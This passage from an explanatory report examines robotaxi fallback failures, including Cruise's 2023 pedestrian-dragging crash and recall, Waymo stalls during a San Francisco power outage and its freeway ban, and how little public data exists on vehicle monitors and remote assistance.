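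Exponent concluded that the car might have hit the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own timings. The Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before the car's last chance to brake, so the car should have stopped in time if it had braked promptly after that collision. Koopman also argues that the car could have avoided her by reacting as soon as she entered its lane, but by Exponent's figures that would have left no time for the software to detect her.

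### Why the car pulled over

The car's software was designed to choose between staying still and pulling over after a collision. Exponent traces the wrong choice through three steps:

1. The software used its record of nearby objects to work out where the impact had occurred. The pedestrian was mostly hidden from the relevant laser scanners, which could detect only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one.
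2. A side impact called for a milder response. Instead of making an emergency stop, the car had to stop in the outermost lane.
3. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the wrong label for the lane edge. The software therefore rejected the position and moved the car forward.

The software had also stopped classifying the pedestrian correctly just before the impact, but Exponent found that this did not affect the pull-over. The software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person when choosing its response to a collision. The error about her position did affect the pull-over. Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed, so repairing or replacing a failed component would not have helped.

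A much simpler check ended the pull-over when it detected that the left rear wheel was not turning in step with the others. The system entered a degraded state and stopped the car, although the software never identified a trapped person. Koopman notes that the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 m) if it had not stopped. The check worked because it responded to abnormal motion and did not depend on the mistaken reconstruction of the crash.

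Remote assistance connected within about five seconds, but the car was already pulling over, having waited only a twentieth of a second after stopping. Fortune (2024) reports that the internal investigation could not establish exactly what the remote team saw. Koopman recommends that after a collision a car wait briefly for remote assistance and stay still until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone who might be underneath. He suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over quickly.

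No. 157's ban on moving again might not have prevented this, even if the regulation had applied to robotaxis. The ban covers the end of a minimum risk manoeuvre, but the Cruise car first stopped by emergency braking, after which No. 157 allows a car to drive on. Another clause requires the system to respond appropriately, for example by stopping, to any collision that a careful driver would notice. Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have noticed this impact and stayed stopped to investigate. But a car can follow such a rule only if its software correctly works out what has happened.

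### What the recall changed

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed on 2 November, covers 950 driverless systems. It describes the defect as pulling over when the car should stay still, which could happen after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise updated the collision-detection software and said the update would have kept the car stationary in the October crash. The recall did not address the car's failure to anticipate that the pedestrian might enter its lane.

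Cruise estimated that the defect could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over 5 million miles. The chance of at least one such collision in the first 5 million miles would be about 5% if they happened once per 100 million miles on average, and about 39% if they happened once per 10 million. One crash is too little evidence to determine the rate, but it makes a rate near one per 100 million miles less plausible. Even at the higher rate, ordinary test driving would probably miss the defect, so engineers would need to simulate people lying close to or under the car.

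### When stopping is the problem

Staying still would have been the right choice for the Cruise car, but it can cause serious problems when many cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes Waymo robotaxis stopping in the street with their hazard lights flashing. Some stopped in the middle of intersections, and other cars had to swerve around them, according to the Associated Press' *Waymos Caused Chaos During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

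Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the delays partly to remote assistance. Its cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 unlit lights that day, but the surge in requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. The company suspended its service and had the cars pull over and park.

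In a hypothetical example, 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 40 requests a minute. That is plenty if ten cars a minute need help, but if 400 cars send requests at the same time, the last one waits ten minutes. A power cut affects every car in the area, so safety estimates that treat each car's alarms as independent don't account for this delay.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks, and warns that hundreds of stationary robotaxis could block emergency services after an earthquake or fire. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city. A legal commentary from Stanford CIS adds that some robotaxis were blocking each other. Clearing them may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

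Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross unlit intersections "more decisively". This should reduce needless requests for help, but it also makes it more important for the cars to detect when they do need it.

More than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, according to *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026), an Oddity Central post that cites local traffic police. Some passengers were stuck for up to 90 minutes because they either could not open the doors or were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. The cause of the stoppage was still unclear in early April.

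Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that some Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. The Machine Record's incident registry entry, *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, adds that some cars needed towing and no injuries were reported. A car can pull over only while it has enough power and somewhere to go, so the decision to leave the road has to come before the battery is empty.

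### Cars that should have stopped

Waymo's cars have also kept driving when they should have slowed or stopped. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways from 11 November 2026, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo stated that the construction incident involved no injuries or collisions.

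The company then suspended freeway rides in all its markets. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company also issued a recall, to be carried out through a software update. The recall covered problems with closed freeway lanes and intersections where people direct traffic by hand.

UN Regulation No. 157 lists roadworks and approaching police vehicles as events that may require a handover to the driver. A robotaxi has to manage them by itself or with remote help. If it does not detect that the situation is unusual, it will not request help, regardless of the size of the remote team.

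### What the public can learn about monitors in use

Public information is most complete for crashes and least complete for needless interventions. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Cruise after receiving two mandatory reports of crashes with pedestrians. It also found two cases in which Cruise cars had moved too close to pedestrians on crossings, but those came from public reports.

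| Outcome | What the public may learn | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | Stoppages that people film or companies describe | Numbers of alarms and needless stops, and how long they lasted |
| Missed failures | Crashes and recalls | Whether a monitor raised an alarm, and how early |
| Unsuccessful fallbacks | Serious cases that lead to investigations | How often fallbacks start, and how often they succeed |

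Waymo, for example, reported that its cars crossed roughly 7,000 unlit signals during the power cut, but did not report how many requests, stalled cars or long waits there were. Seventy stalls would be about one for every 100 crossings, while 700 would be one for every ten. To work out how many requests were false alarms, Waymo would also need to estimate how often the cars would have crossed safely without help.

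Crash reports can leave out the fallback. Cruise's one-day and ten-day reports to NHTSA did not mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian, though Smith (2024) notes that its 30-day report did. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met with regulators the day after the crash. The firm concluded that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish that staff intended to mislead regulators. Staff had planned to show a full video of the crash, but connection problems probably interfered with it in three of the meetings, and staff did not explain the dragging aloud.

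The first two reports described the collision but not the recovery action that made the injuries worse. Even Exponent's published analysis has large redactions, including in its description of how the software chooses a response to a collision.

Data from cars with drivers are also hard to interpret because a takeover, as in the *BATON* recordings, does not always mean that the system failed. Regulation No. 157 requires a data recorder that can be used to reconstruct interactions between the system and the driver. Regulators could use these records to count how often drivers failed to respond and how often cars began a minimum risk manoeuvre.

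To compare fleets, outsiders would need these counts per mile driven, the number of remote requests and the waiting times. They would also need someone to review a sample of cases to establish whether each intervention was necessary. The new Global Technical Regulation requires monitoring and reporting after deployment, but outsiders can calculate these rates only if authorities or companies publish the counts.
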